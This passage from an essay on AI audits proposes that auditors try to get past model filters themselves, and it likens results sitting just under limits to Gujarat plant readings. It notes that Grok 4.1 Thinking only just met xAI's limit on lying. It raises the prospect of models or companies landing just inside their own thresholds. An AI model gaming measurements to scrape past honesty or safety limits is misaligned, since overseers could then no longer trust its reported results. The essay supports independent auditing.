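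Auditors can guard against this by testing results as well as procedures, for example by trying to get past the filter themselves and publishing how often they succeed. Comparing many audits also helps. In Gujarat, the suspicious sign was the number of plants with readings just under the limit. xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking only just met the company's limit on lying. One result like that proves nothing, but if a company's models kept landing just inside its own limits, it would be worth having a second team repeat the measurements.
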